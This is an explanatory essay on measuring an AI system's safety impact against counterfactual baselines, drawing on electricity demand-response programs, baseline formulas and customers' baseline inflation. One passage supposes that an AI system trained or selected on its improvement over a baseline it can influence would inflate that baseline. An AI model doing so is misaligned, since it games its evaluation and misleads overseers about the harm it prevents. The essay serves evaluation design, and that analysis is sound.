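# Measuring an AI system's safety impact when it can influence the baseline

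## The problem of measuring something that did not happen

The safety impact of an AI system is the difference between the harm that occurs with the system in use and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so evaluators have to estimate it. If the system's behavior influences the estimate, the system can receive too much credit or too little blame. Electricity markets have had a simpler version of this problem for decades.

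Suppose a factory agrees to cut its electricity use on a hot afternoon, when the grid is short of power. The buyer owes it money for the electricity it did not use, so someone has to estimate how much it would have used. In an example from the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB), the estimate is 350 kilowatts, the meter shows 275, and the facility gets credit for the difference of 75. The 350 is calculated, not metered, and if the calculation is too high, the buyer pays for a cut that never happened.

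### Paying customers to use less

Demand response is the practice of paying electricity customers to use less when the grid is under strain or prices are high. The main buyers of these reductions in the United States are regional grid operators, which run the wholesale markets where power plants sell to utilities. The sellers are large users such as factories, or "aggregators" that bundle the reductions of many smaller users, as the law firm Stafford Rosenbaum notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Affirms FERC Authority Over Demand Response*. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Fed. Energy Regulatory Comm'n v. Elec. Power Supply Ass'n* (2016) that on "a muggy August day" it can be cheaper and more reliable to pay users to use less than to pay power plants to produce more.

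The savings arise because operators call on cheap plants before expensive ones. In busy hours, the next plant can cost far more than the last, so a small drop in demand lowers the price for everybody. In a simulation by PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and parts of 13 states, a 3 percent cut in load during the 100 busiest hours corresponded to a price drop of 6 to 12 percent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity, cited that result in the rule that governs these payments, *Demand Response Compensation in Organized Wholesale Energy Markets* (2011).

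Under the rule, operators pay the same market price for a unit of electricity saved as for a unit generated, provided that the cut can replace generation and saves the remaining buyers more than it costs them. Suppose buyers want 1,000 megawatt-hours at $100 each, and a cut of 10 lowers the price to $97. Buyers save $3 on each of the remaining 990 megawatt-hours, or $2,970, and the cut costs $97 for each of the 10 saved, or $970. FERC charges that cost to the buyers in the area where the price falls, since they gain from it. If the 10 megawatt-hours exist only because someone overestimated what a customer would have used, the price stays at $100 and the same buyers pay $1,000 for a cut that did not happen.

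Demand response in the seven US wholesale markets totaled 33,272 megawatts in 2024, enough to meet about 6.5 percent of peak demand, according to FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025). Operators are also using it more often. PJM used it on nine days in 2026 up to October 15, compared with eight days from 2015 through 2024, according to EconoTimes's *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026).

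An event is a period in which one of these programs asks customers to cut their use. The baseline is an estimate of what a customer would have used during that period had there been no event, and the reference period is the set of days whose data go into the estimate. *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* (Ellman and Xiao, 2021) gives a simple case with a five-day reference period. For an event on day 9, the program computes the baseline from the customer's use on the five most recent days without an event. Real formulas are more elaborate, but most start from the customer's own past use.

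FERC defines demand response as a reduction from customers' "expected consumption", so the baseline is part of the definition of what is being sold, even though no meter records it. The commission reasoned that without a figure for expected use, an operator cannot tell whether a customer it paid has reduced consumption.

A grid operator can avoid the estimate by capping a customer's use instead of measuring the reduction. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, explains in *Demand Response Baseline Methodologies* (2024) that some customers' electricity use is too erratic to predict. In its emergency program, such a customer can promise to drop to a fixed level, whatever it was using beforehand, and ERCOT does not estimate what it would otherwise have used. This guarantees a ceiling on the customer's load but does not show how much the customer changed its use. A plant that happens to be idle when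 the call comes can meet its obligation by doing nothing.

### True effect and baseline error

The measurement has the same form for any harm, that is, for any outcome where lower is better. Let Y be the outcome that occurred, Y0 the true counterfactual (what would in fact have happened without the action), and B the baseline. The evaluator can compute only B − Y. Adding and subtracting Y0 splits this credit into two parts:

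credit = B − Y = (Y0 − Y) + (B − Y0)

The first bracket is the true effect and the second is the baseline error. The equation is an identity, so it holds however the evaluator arrived at B.

If the factory had already planned to shut down one production line that afternoon, it would have used 320 kilowatts anyway. The true reduction is then 320 − 275 = 45 kilowatts, and the baseline error is 350 − 320 = 30, but the factory collects payment for the apparent reduction of 75. The buyer sees the baseline of 350 and the actual use of 275, and can't tell from them that 30 of the 75 kilowatts are fictitious.

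The baseline can also be too low. If the afternoon was unusually hot and the factory would have used 370 kilowatts, its true reduction was 95 kilowatts, and it is not paid for 20 of them. *Design of Electricity Demand-Response Programs*, a theoretical analysis of utilities that pay households for cuts, attributes both errors to the fact that the utility observes consumption but not the underlying demand. It also finds that deliberately raising the baseline, which should make cutting more attractive, can lead to a smaller cut. The choice of baseline can therefore change the true effect as well as the error in measuring it.

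When measuring harm, the sign of the effect matters as much as its size, and an error in the baseline can reverse the sign. Suppose 12 serious incidents occur in a year under an AI system, and 10 would have occurred without it. The system added 2 incidents. If the evaluator overestimates the baseline by 3, putting it at 13, the system appears to have prevented 1.

### Moving the estimate and moving the world

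A measured party can change B without changing Y0. The factory could leave machines running on the days that make up its reference period. Ellman and Xiao build their model around this possibility. Each customer has a default load for each day, which the model takes as given, and chooses how far to depart from it. Extra use on an ordinary day raises the baseline for later events, and therefore the later payment, but doesn't change the default load on the event day. This is baseline inflation, and it affects only the second bracket of the formula. An auditor who knew the default load could correct for it completely.

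A measured party can also change Y0 itself. Consider a system that helps pharmacists catch dangerous errors in prescriptions. At first, pharmacists let through 10 such errors per 100,000 prescriptions without the system and 6 with it, so the effect is 4. Some years later, the pharmacists have lost the habit of checking (there is a similar worry about doctors who work with AI), and without the system they would let through 14. The system has also deteriorated, and 9 errors now get through with it running. Even if the evaluator has perfect knowledge, so that B equals Y0 and the baseline error is zero, the system's credit rises from 4 to 14 − 9 = 5, although more patients come to harm than at the start.

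The 5 is the correct answer to the question of what would happen if the pharmacies switched the system off tomorrow. But if the pharmacists would have kept their skill had the system never arrived, the correct answer to the question of what its arrival has done is 10 − 9 = 1. Both figures already assume perfect data, so better data will not settle which question to ask.

The same calculation penalizes a system that teaches its users. Suppose pharmacists learned from the system's corrections and would now let through only 8 errors without it. If the system still holds the figure at 6, its credit would fall from 4 to 2, even though its introduction still accounts for the whole drop from 10 to 6. Rewarding a system for the difference between outcomes with it and outcomes after its removal therefore rewards dependence, even if nobody intends that.

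Electricity has mild cases of this too. A factory might put off replacing an inefficient motor because lower use would leave it with a smaller reduction to sell. Its baseline is accurate, since it really would have used the extra power, but that power is still wasted.

### The comparators for a deployed AI

An evaluator has to compare a deployed AI system with its own past record, people working without it, or rival systems. The system may affect each of these baselines.

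The past record is the nearest equivalent of a reference period. If a system performs badly in the months that will later serve as the comparison, or if its developer records incidents more thoroughly in those months, ordinary performance afterwards looks like progress. The record can also mislead without any misconduct. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, told FERC that when a customer sells cuts in its electricity use on many consecutive days, its baseline can stop reflecting normal use. It wanted to limit the hours or days in which a customer could sell, so that it could still estimate normal use. The problem is harder for an AI system in continuous use, since the last period without it lies further back every year.

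An evaluator can run an experiment to compare people who use an AI with unaided people, but "unaided" is hard to define. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who run "human uplift studies", which measure how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Fifteen of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed were randomized trials, with a control group that went without the AI under study. The practitioners had trouble defining "without AI". Some studies gave the control group ordinary internet search, and others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI assistants, so any measured effect is relative to whichever tools the control group keeps.

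Participants can also contaminate the control group, either because those who have the AI pass on what they learned (spillover) or because those who are supposed to go without it use it or something similar anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably could not get the drug. Seven of the 16 studies looked at whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm, so a higher score was worse. If control participants in these studies quietly use a comparable model, their scores rise, the gap between the groups narrows, and the model under test looks safer than it is.

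Rival systems are not a fixed baseline either. A competitor may train on a leading system's outputs, copy its safeguards, or relax its own standards once the leader has done so. Paskov and colleagues report a related concern that reference points drift as openly available models improve and AI spreads into everyday tools. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the gradual drift hides a large change in absolute capability. If a system and its rival each cause five more incidents than last year, B and Y in the formula rise by the same amount and the credit does not change.

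A system can inflate its baseline without scheming. Ellman and Xiao note that automated controls acting for a customer can raise payments by increasing use outside events, just as the customer could. Because the payment depends on the baseline, a controller that maximizes payment will do this whenever the extra payment exceeds the cost. The same would hold for an AI system that developers train or select on its measured improvement over a baseline it can influence.

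### Why electricity is a useful model, and where it falls short

The most important similarity between demand response and the AI case is that the party that receives the credit also generates much of the data behind the baseline. Demand response is also useful to study because events recur, payments are in dollars, operators have published their formulas, and regulators have had to decide what counts as cheating. FERC warned in its 2011 rule that reductions that are "not genuine" may violate its ban on market manipulation, and it later pursued paper mills in Maine over their baselines.

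The main limit of the comparison is that Y is harder to measure for safety than for electricity. In electricity only the counterfactual is in doubt, because a meter records what the customer used. FERC counts 128.4 million advanced meters in the United States at the end of 2023, about 77 percent of all meters, and each takes a reading at least every hour. Safety has no equivalent meter. People disagree about whether an event was an incident, how bad it was and whether the AI caused it, and the system or its developer may control the logs. If the recorded outcome is R instead of Y, the credit becomes B − R. The formula then gains a third term, Y − R, for harm that occurred but went unrecorded, and even a perfect baseline would not remove this term.

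An AI system's effect on safety is even harder to measure when the harm is rare. Paskov and colleagues observe that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behavior rather than averages. Suppose a certain kind of disaster would strike on average once every two years without a given AI system, and the system halves that rate. If disasters occur independently of one another, the chance of a year with no disaster is about 78 percent with the system and 61 percent without it. One quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the system helped.

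## How electricity programs estimate a baseline

Computing a baseline from a customer's past use requires choosing which past days to look at, which of them to leave out, how to combine the rest, and whether to correct the result for conditions on the day of the event. DNV KEMA's *Development of Demand Response Mechanism* (2013) lists these choices in a survey of six US grid operators.

These decisions can change the payment considerably. Suppose a customer used 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 95, 110, 100, 105 and 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between 4 and 5 p.m. on the last ten ordinary weekdays. The next weekday is an event day, and the customer uses 80 kWh in that hour.

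### Averages of recent days

The California grid operator's traditional rule is "10 of 10". The operator counts back from the event, skipping weekends, holidays and earlier event days, until it has ten days. It then averages the customer's use over those days separately for each hour of the event. In the example above, the ten readings average 100, so the customer gets credit for a cut of 20. The operator skips earlier event days because customers reduced their use on them, and counting them would lower the baseline of anyone who responds often.

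The 10 of 10 rule works badly for homes with air conditioning. Events tend to fall on hot afternoons, and the ten days before were usually cooler. *California ISO Baseline Accuracy Assessment* (Bode and Ciccone, 2017) found that in three programs for such homes, the rule predicted 13 to 14 percent less electricity than the homes used. With a 13 percent underestimate, a home that would have used 100 units and cut 20 gets credit for only 7. Frequent events increase the error, since the operator must go further back to find ten ordinary days.

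Some operators average only the highest days. New York's rule was the highest 5 of 10, which here means 110, 105, 105, 100 and 100. The baseline rises to 104 and the cut to 24. The general formula for an hour of the event is

B = (sum of use in that hour over the X selected days) ÷ X

where the program selects X days from the last Y. PJM took the highest 4 of 5. ERCOT offered a "middle 8 of 10", which drops the highest and lowest days and gives 100 again in this example.

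Basing the estimate on days of high use makes it more accurate when events fall on hot days, but too high when they fall on ordinary ones. Wijaya, Vasirani and Aberer, in *When Bias Matters*, calculated baselines for 782 Irish homes for every hour of 2010. The highest-5-of-10 rule overestimated use by an average of 0.148 kWh an hour, or about 15 percent of the homes' average hourly use of 0.97 kWh. Bode and Ciccone, by contrast, tested their rules on days of high demand on the California grid. The same rule can therefore overestimate use in one program and be about right in another, depending on when the operator calls events.

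New York's operator may have accepted a generous baseline because, according to Wijaya and colleagues, it developed the rule mainly to encourage customers to take part. They also simulated a utility that shares its savings with customers, and found that a generous baseline could raise the utility's own profit if it shared less than about 15 to 20 percent of those savings. But they assumed that customers respond more when the baseline is generous. The theoretical study of household programs described earlier used a different model and found that a higher baseline can lead customers to cut their electricity use by less.

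To show what happens at the other extreme, Wijaya and colleagues introduced a rule that averages the days with the lowest use. In the example, averaging the lowest 5 of 10 days gives a baseline of 96 and a cut of 16. On the Irish data, averaging the lowest 4 of 5 days came closer to actual use than New York's rule in a typical hour, because it ignored the occasional day of unusually high use. But it was also about 7.5 percent too low on average, so it would underpay most customers who really cut their use.

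### Correcting for the day of the event

A program can also use readings from the event day. If the customer used more than its average that morning, perhaps because of the heat or a large order, it would probably have used more in the afternoon too.

Programs usually correct the baseline with a ratio. They divide the customer's actual use in a few hours before the event by the unadjusted baseline for those hours, then multiply the event baseline by the result. Suppose the ten-day average for the late morning is 60 kWh an hour and the customer uses 66. The ratio is 1.1, so the event baseline rises from 100 to 110 and the estimated cut becomes 30. PJM's standard method instead adds the difference, here 6 kWh, which gives a baseline of 106 and a cut of 26.

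California's 10-day method limits the correction to 20 percent in either direction. If the customer had used 90 kWh an hour that morning, the ratio would be 1.5, but the baseline would stop at 120. The cap makes the estimates less erratic and limits what a customer can gain by manipulating its load. It can also block an accurate correction, since a home may need 35 percent more power than usual on an exceptionally hot day. Bode and Ciccone recommended a wider cap of 40 percent for homes.

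Programs leave a gap between the event and the hours they use for the correction, because customers who know that an event is coming may cool their buildings in advance, and air conditioners work harder once it is over. In the California method that DNV KEMA described, the operator used the first three of the four hours before the event. A gap does not help a factory that sends a shift home at noon to prepare for a 4 p.m. event. Its electricity use falls during the hours that determine the correction, so its baseline drops and it loses credit for part of a real cut.

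A correction also needs to be as able to lower the baseline as to raise it. ISO New England changed its asymmetric correction after a 2011 study concluded that such corrections bias the estimated cut in electricity use.

### Weather, similar days and similar customers

A program can use past days that resemble the event day instead of the most recent days. Bode and Ciccone recommended a version for California that looks back 90 days and selects the four whose maximum temperatures were closest to the event day's. PJM has an option that compares the customer's pattern of use. It calculates the hourly differences between each past day and the event day, leaving out the event and the hours next to it, then adds up the squares of those differences and averages the three days with the smallest totals. Both methods fail on a record-breaking day, because no past day resembles it.

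Regression uses past data to estimate how much a customer's electricity use changes with the weather. If a building uses 100 kWh in an hour at 24°C and its estimated use rises by 2.5 kWh for each extra degree, the baseline at 32°C is 120 kWh. ERCOT's version, as DNV KEMA described it, had one equation for the day's total use and 24 more for the share in each hour. The equations included temperature, day of the week, season, and sunrise and sunset times.

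A regression can extend the estimate to temperatures the customer has not yet experienced, but only by assuming that the relationship between temperature and electricity use continues to hold. That assumption fails for an air conditioner already running at full power at 32°C, because it can't use more at 38°C. Customers also have trouble checking the result. ERCOT started with regression and added simpler rules after participants found its calculations hard to reproduce.

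A program that matches customers does not need to find similar days. It finds customers who are not taking part in the event but normally use electricity in almost the same pattern and have the same weather. To estimate the cut in use, it subtracts the participants' average from the matched customers' average and multiplies the difference by the number of participants. If 500 participating homes average 1.6 kWh in an hour and their matches average 2.0 kWh, the estimated cut is 0.4 × 500, or 200 kWh. The matches experience the same heat wave or public holiday as the participants, so the program does not need to model the effect of either.

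But customers who looked alike in the past may behave differently during an event. For instance, the people who sign up for a program may be the ones who are out in the afternoon. Bode and Ciccone proposed that a provider use at least 150 comparison customers and check on at least 20 days without events that the groups behave alike. They also noted that some companies cannot get meter data for people outside their programs. Large factories are hard to match because there are few of them and their patterns of use vary widely.

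### The last reading and the fixed level

For services that last only minutes, operators often compare a customer's use just before the event with use during it. If the customer was using 98 kWh an hour before the event and drops to 80, the cut is 18 kWh an hour. This works because little else changes in a few minutes. Over several hours, use can fall for other reasons, so an office building that empties at 5 p.m. would earn credit for a drop that would have happened anyway.

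PJM has a version for longer events that averages readings from before and after the event, again leaving gaps around it. PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), which covers emergency programs, recommends this version for customers whose electricity use is steady and does not depend on the weather.

A program can also hold the customer to a fixed level. ERCOT's version, described earlier, does not estimate the change in use, but PJM calculates a credit from a fixed level in its capacity market, where it pays customers in advance to be available in emergencies. The summer formula is

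credit = peak load contribution − (metered use × loss factor)

The peak load contribution is the customer's assigned share of the system's peak demand, and the loss factor accounts for electricity lost in the wires. If the contribution is 120 and losses are negligible, a customer using 80 gets credit for 40, even if it would otherwise have used only 85 that day. The credit then greatly overstates the customer's actual reduction of 5. It makes more sense as a measure of capacity, since PJM had to plan for 120 and needed only 80.

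Under another option, PJM estimates what the customer would have used, calculates the cut from that estimate and from the peak load contribution, and credits the smaller cut. With an estimate of 85, the customer in this example would get credit for 5 instead of 40.

### How accurate the rules are

To test a baseline rule, analysts apply it to ordinary days as if an event had occurred. Nobody asked the customer to cut use on those days, so actual use Y is also the true counterfactual Y0, and any gap between the baseline and metered use is baseline error. Bode and Ciccone call these "placebo days".

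Bias is the tendency to err in one direction. Precision is how close a typical estimate comes to the truth, whichever way it misses. A common pair of measures is

bias = average of (B − Y) ÷ average of Y

typical error = √(average of (B − Y)²) ÷ average of Y

Suppose a customer uses 100 on each of two placebo days. A rule that predicts 90 and then 110 has no bias and a typical error of 10 percent. A rule that predicts 105 both times has a typical error of only 5 percent, but it overpays every time. (DNV KEMA and the Australian market operator use "accuracy" for the typical error, while Bode and Ciccone use it for lack of bias.)

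Bode and Ciccone tested 36 kinds of baseline using hourly readings from nearly 104,000 customers in eight California programs. They ran the tests on groups of customers, repeating them hundreds of times with slightly different samples. In two programs made up mainly of large industrial customers, the 10 of 10 baseline had a bias of less than 1 percent and typical errors of 3 and 4 percent. In the largest residential program, 10 of 10 had a bias of −13.1 percent and a typical error of 17.9 percent. Using the highest 5 of 10 with a 40 percent cap reduced the bias to −4.0 percent and the typical error to 8.6 percent. The new rule changed both the choice of days and the cap, so these figures do not show how much each contributed. A randomly chosen comparison group did better than either rule, with a bias of 0.4 percent and a typical error of 5.1 percent.

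A test on Australian businesses isolates the effect of the same-day correction. For the second phase of *Development of Demand Response Mechanism* (2013), DNV KEMA tested nine rules, each with and without corrections, on a random sample of about 2,500 customers and 83 days on which an event would have been likely. Adding the morning difference to the baseline reduced the median customer's typical error under the 10 of 10 rule from 15.1 percent to 10.3 percent. A capped ratio reduced it to 10.9 percent, so the cap made the baseline only slightly less accurate. These results exclude the 15 percent of customers with the most erratic use. Among the rest, one in ten still had a typical error above 22 percent. DNV KEMA did not test regression, partly because earlier studies had found that it did no better than simpler rules.

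The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) now uses 10 of 10 with a 20 percent cap in its wholesale program, along with a 4-day version for weekends and holidays. It tests each site before accepting it and again twice a year. Among the sites that passed the May 2025 tests, typical errors averaged 12.7 to 16.9 percent, depending on the version of the rule, and biases averaged around 1 percent, according to AEMO's *Wholesale Demand Response Annual Report* (2025). AEMO allows a bias of up to 4 percent. In March 2025, after participants complained that the requirements were too restrictive, it began a trial that raised the limit on typical error from 20 to 30 percent.

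An error of 20 or 30 percent is large compared with the reductions many customers make. If a customer would have used 100 units and cuts 10, a baseline 5 percent too high gives a credit of 15, which is 50 percent more than the true reduction. The problem is worst for single homes. In the Irish data, the best of the five rules that Wijaya and colleagues compared in detail had an average error of 0.51 kWh an hour, more than half of average use. Pooling customers helps because many of their errors cancel. Bode and Ciccone measured errors only for groups, since the California operator settles payments for pools of customers.

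A program can overpay even when its baseline rule is unbiased, if the rule is imprecise. Suppose two homes would each use 1 kWh without the program and still use 1 kWh with it. The program sets one baseline at 1.1 kWh and the other at 0.9. The errors cancel, but the program pays the first home for an apparent cut of 0.1 kWh and does not charge the second for an apparent increase. Wijaya and colleagues found this effect in a simulation, where customers who cut nothing still collected money as a group. A program can avoid it by calculating one baseline for the whole pool, as California does, so that the errors cancel before it calculates the payment.

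### Why an accurate rule can be easy to game

All of these tests use past days on which the customer had no event to respond to, and AEMO's *WDRM* describes the operator's own test this way. The tests show how well a rule predicts customers' ordinary electricity use, but not how well it predicts their use when they know the rule determines their pay. Most of the 36 baselines in the California study had never been used to pay anyone, so the customers could not have been reacting to them.

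The same-day correction brought the largest improvement in the Australian test, but morning readings are a good predictor only as long as nobody has a reason to change them. A customer can cheaply raise its baseline by using more electricity that morning. In the earlier example, using an extra 6 kWh in each of three morning hours, or 18 kWh in all, raises the baseline by 10 percent. If the event lasts four hours at a baseline of 100 kWh per hour, the customer's credit grows by 40 kWh.

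The choice of days has a similar effect. Under 10 of 10, using an extra 10 kWh in one hour of a reference day raises that hour's baseline by 1 kWh. Under the highest 5 of 10, it raises the baseline by 2 kWh if that day is among the five, and the customer can ignore the other five days.

A customer can inflate its baseline and still pass the accuracy test. Suppose it wastes an extra 10 kWh in the relevant hour every day. Each reading and each baseline rises by 10 kWh, so the differences between them stay the same. The typical error falls slightly as a percentage of average use, because the average is larger. The error appears only on an event day, when the customer stops wasting the 10 kWh, and nobody can observe the true counterfactual for that day.

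Analysts know about this gap. The working group behind the California study considered the potential for gaming separately when it chose among rules that were about equally accurate. Wijaya and colleagues left for future work the question of how far customers can manipulate a baseline.

### The rules that US operators use

DNV KEMA's survey gives the main rules for weekday events in July 2013:

| Operator | Baseline | Correction on the day |
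|---|---|---|
| California | 10 of 10 | Ratio, capped at 20% |
| MISO (Midwest) | 10 of 10 | None, a ratio capped at 20%, or weather |
| New York | Highest 5 of 10 | Optional, for weather |
| PJM | Highest 4 of 5 | Added difference, or weather |
| ERCOT (Texas) | Middle 8 of 10, regression, or similar pairs of days | Ratio |
| New England | Rolling average | Added difference |

Some of these rules have probably changed since. Bode and Ciccone's 2017 proposal for California, which needed FERC's approval, kept 10 of 10 for businesses on weekdays but replaced it with the highest 5 of 10 for homes. It also offered weather matching and comparison groups to both.

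PJM's *Manual 11* (2025), which covers its energy market, still adds a same-day difference to the standard baseline. The company that enrolls a customer must test the baseline on 60 recent days, and the typical error should not exceed 20 percent. If it does, the company can propose an alternative, such as the match on similar days or the average of readings before and after the event. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026), on revisions that went to a vote in July 2026, lists changes to customer registration but none to the baseline.

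The emergency rules that took effect in June 2026 give the company more discretion. Under one option, it picks whichever of the last ten days best represents what the customer would have used. In the worked example, it could pick the day with 110 kWh and claim a cut of 30 kWh. PJM requires the data for all ten days so that it can check the choice.

Australia is adding alternatives too. AEMO's *Baseline Methodology Register* has included two of three newly approved rules since February 2026. The third is a "highest 5 of 10" rule for customers whose electricity use depends on the weather. It is more complex and was to be added later.

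### The equivalent choices for an AI evaluator

An evaluator measuring how much harm an AI system prevents can choose among similar baselines. In the table, "harm" means whatever outcome the evaluator counts, such as serious incidents per 100,000 cases.

| Baseline for the AI system | Electricity equivalent | What the evaluator compares | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | Average of recent days | Harm now and harm in an earlier period | Conditions have changed, or the system was already in use |
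| Adjusted past record | Same-day correction or regression | Harm now and past harm, corrected for the number and difficulty of cases | The system affects the figures used for the correction |
| Matched comparator | Matched customers | Harm with the system and harm among similar users without it | The groups differ in unmeasured ways, or the system affects both |
| Fixed standard | Fixed load level | Harm now and a limit set in advance | Meeting the limit does not show that the system made a difference |

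## How customers shift their own baselines

To inflate a baseline, a customer has to use and pay for extra electricity on ordinary days, then wait for an event that may never come. Ellman and Xiao worked out when this is profitable for a customer who knows the program's rules but not the dates of future events.

### What an extra kilowatt-hour is worth

Suppose the baseline is the plain average of the customer's use on the last N days without an event. If the customer uses an extra a kWh in the relevant hours of one such day, the average rises by a/N and stays higher until that day drops out of the reference period. Each event in the meantime earns the customer an extra r·a/N, where r is the rebate per kWh. If the customer expects M such events and the extra use costs c(a), its best choice is the a that maximizes

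(M·r/N)·a − c(a)

On an event day, the customer does not need to think ahead, because the program excludes that day from later baselines. The customer cuts its use until cutting one more kWh would cost it more than the rebate.

To find M, assume that every day has the same probability p of being an event day. An ordinary day stays in the reference period until N later ordinary days have replaced it. On average, p/(1 − p) events occur before each replacement. When p is 0.02, that is about one event for every 49 ordinary days. Adding up over N replacements gives

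M = N·p/(1 − p)

When we put this into the first expression, N cancels, and each extra kWh brings in r·p/(1 − p).

A customer's incentive to inflate a baseline is the same however long the reference period is. In a longer period, each day counts for less in the average but stays in it for longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. This holds if the baseline is a plain average, the chance of an event is constant, and the program charges customers who exceed their baselines. Enough of the season must also remain for the day to drop out of the reference period, and extra use on the season's last day earns nothing.

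A program run by Consolidated Edison, a utility serving New York City, pays $3 per kWh and tells customers to expect about three events a year. With a summer season of roughly 150 days, p is 0.02, and an extra kWh on an ordinary day is worth $3 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 6 cents. A customer with a battery can charge it during the relevant hours and use the power later. This is profitable because the electricity lost in the battery costs only about 2 cents per kWh. Running appliances for no purpose would lose money, since it costs the full retail price of 20 cents per kWh.

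By the same formula, running appliances breaks even when one day in 16 is an event day, and the battery breaks even at about one event per season.

### A simulated program in New York

Ellman and Xiao simulated customers in a program like Consolidated Edison's, with a baseline that averages the highest 5 of the last 10 ordinary days. During an event, a simulated customer can cut 1 kWh by using a battery, which costs 2 cents, and a second kWh by doing without appliances, an inconvenience that Ellman and Xiao value at $2. Both cost less than the $3 rebate, so the customer cuts 2 kWh at each event, or 6 kWh over the season.

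In Ellman and Xiao's *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, an earlier version of the work, a customer who cannot inflate its baseline collects $18.00, spends $6.10 and keeps $11.90. A customer who can inflate it appears to cut its use by 9 kWh, collects $27.00 and keeps $19.40, which is 63 percent more. Its true reduction is still 6 kWh, so the utility pays 50 percent more for the same reduction.

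Inflating the baseline adds only $1.50 to the customer's costs, which covers about 75 days of charging the battery at 2 cents a day. The customer needs to charge it on only about half of the ordinary days, because the program ignores the five lowest days in every ten. When Ellman and Xiao changed the rule to a plain average of five days, the customer had to charge it almost daily, but the utility's cost was about the same.

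Inflating the baseline pays better when the customer can tell roughly when events will come. In another simulation, two consecutive days each had a 50 percent chance of an event, and the other days had a lower chance, keeping the expected total at three. Just before those two days, the customer can expect one event soon. If an extra kWh raises the baseline by a fifth of a kWh, it is worth about $3 ÷ 5, or 60 cents, and running appliances for no purpose becomes profitable. The utility's cost per kWh of true reduction was 70 percent higher than with no inflation. Utilities tend to call events during heat waves, so the waste on the days before adds to demand that is already high.

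A customer can benefit from shifting its baseline even with imperfect forecasts. Ellman and Xiao estimated the chance of an event from New York temperatures, then gave the customer weather forecasts with errors of 5 degrees. The customer still got 90 percent of the benefit it would have had with perfect forecasts. Even a customer that assumed an event was equally likely every day did better than one that did not shift its baseline.

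In these weather-based simulations, shorter reference periods generally led to more inflation, though not at every step. When events cluster in hot weather, a customer can concentrate its extra use in the few days before a cluster, and those days make up a larger share of a short reference period. Averaging only the highest half of the days also led to more inflation than averaging all of them.

### What penalties do

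Some programs charge customers who use more than their baseline during an event, while others pay them nothing. Consolidated Edison's program does both, depending on how the customer enrolls. It does not penalize customers who enroll directly, but it reduces the payment to an aggregator's pool when a customer in the pool exceeds their baseline.

Penalties matter when a customer's normal use varies a lot from day to day. On a day of very high use, the customer may be unable to get below its baseline, and without a penalty it then has no reason to cut its use. With a penalty, each kWh it saves is worth $3 whether its use is above or below the baseline. Ellman and Xiao simulated such a customer with an efficient battery, which costs 2 cents per kWh shifted, and with a less efficient one, which costs 5 cents.

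| Cost of shifting 1 kWh | Penalty | True reduction (kWh) | Apparent reduction (kWh) | Utility's cost per true kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | No | 3.7 | 6.3 | $5.20 |
| 2 cents | Yes | 6.0 | 8.9 | $4.40 |
| 5 cents | No | 2.9 | 2.9 | $3.00 |
| 5 cents | Yes | 6.0 | 8.8 | $4.40 |

In both cases the penalty restores the full true reduction of 6 kWh. With the inefficient battery, it also makes inflating the baseline profitable, which it wasn't without the penalty. Without a penalty, a higher baseline pays off only at events where the customer uses less than the baseline, so the 6 cents from the formula shrinks, apparently to between 2 and 5 cents.

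In these figures, Ellman and Xiao probably counted only the payments that resulted from the customer's own actions and left out money the customer would collect for doing nothing. A customer who behaves the same way can never earn less in total when the utility waives penalties, yet the simulated customer with the efficient battery keeps $12.50 without penalties and $17.60 with them. A utility that waives penalties also pays customers whose use happens to be low on the day, so it would probably spend more than the $3.00 in the table.

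The economist Severin Borenstein describes how abruptly the incentive to save electricity changes at the baseline. In his example in *Peak-Time Rebates*, electricity costs 20 cents per kWh and the rebate is 60 cents, so saving a kWh is worth 80 cents to a customer below the baseline but only 20 cents to one above it. Borenstein estimates that on a typical event day, nearly half of all customers are so far above their baselines that they have no chance of a rebate.

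Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, derived the point at which such a customer gives up. They treat the customer's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next one. Here the situation includes the customer's recent use, whether today is an event day, and how much the customer values electricity today. In a program without penalties, the customer responds to an event only if its baseline is at least

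threshold = (loss from cutting ÷ r) + reduced use

Suppose a customer would use 10 kWh on a hot day, and cutting to 8 would cost it $4.50 in lost comfort, net of the savings on its bill. At a rebate of $3 per kWh, it gains from cutting only if its baseline is above 8 + 4.50 ÷ 3, or 9.5 kWh. With a baseline of 9, the cut would earn only $3, so the customer keeps using 10. If it has inflated its baseline to 10.5, the cut earns $7.50, so it cuts. The utility pays for half a kWh more than the customer cut, but gets a true reduction of 2 kWh that it would otherwise have missed. Inflation can therefore bring some real reductions in a program without penalties, though not in the New York example above, where the customer would have cut 2 kWh anyway.

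Wang and Tang also prove that a customer trying to maximize its benefit never uses less than its normal amount on an ordinary day, or more than its normal amount on an event day. Unlike the customer who runs appliances for no purpose, this customer gets some value from the extra electricity, such as a slightly cooler room. The first bit of extra electricity is worth almost as much to the customer as it costs, so inflating the baseline slightly can pay even when the expected rebate is far below the retail price.

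They estimated the resulting inflation using data from one apartment for 93 weekdays in seasons of peak consumption, with random variation added. Events occurred on about 30 percent of days. With a retail price of 12 cents per kWh, a rebate of 18 cents led to more inflation than one of 12 cents, and a rebate of 6 cents led to almost none if the baseline averaged all of the last seven ordinary days. We can't infer from one apartment how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the direction agrees with Ellman and Xiao's formula, in which the gain is proportional to the rebate.

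### Inflating the same-day correction

Customers have less reason to inflate their baselines on ordinary days, because an event may not follow. Once a program has announced an event, that uncertainty is gone. If the program corrects the baseline for a customer's use that morning, the customer can inflate the correction by using more then, and be sure of a payment.

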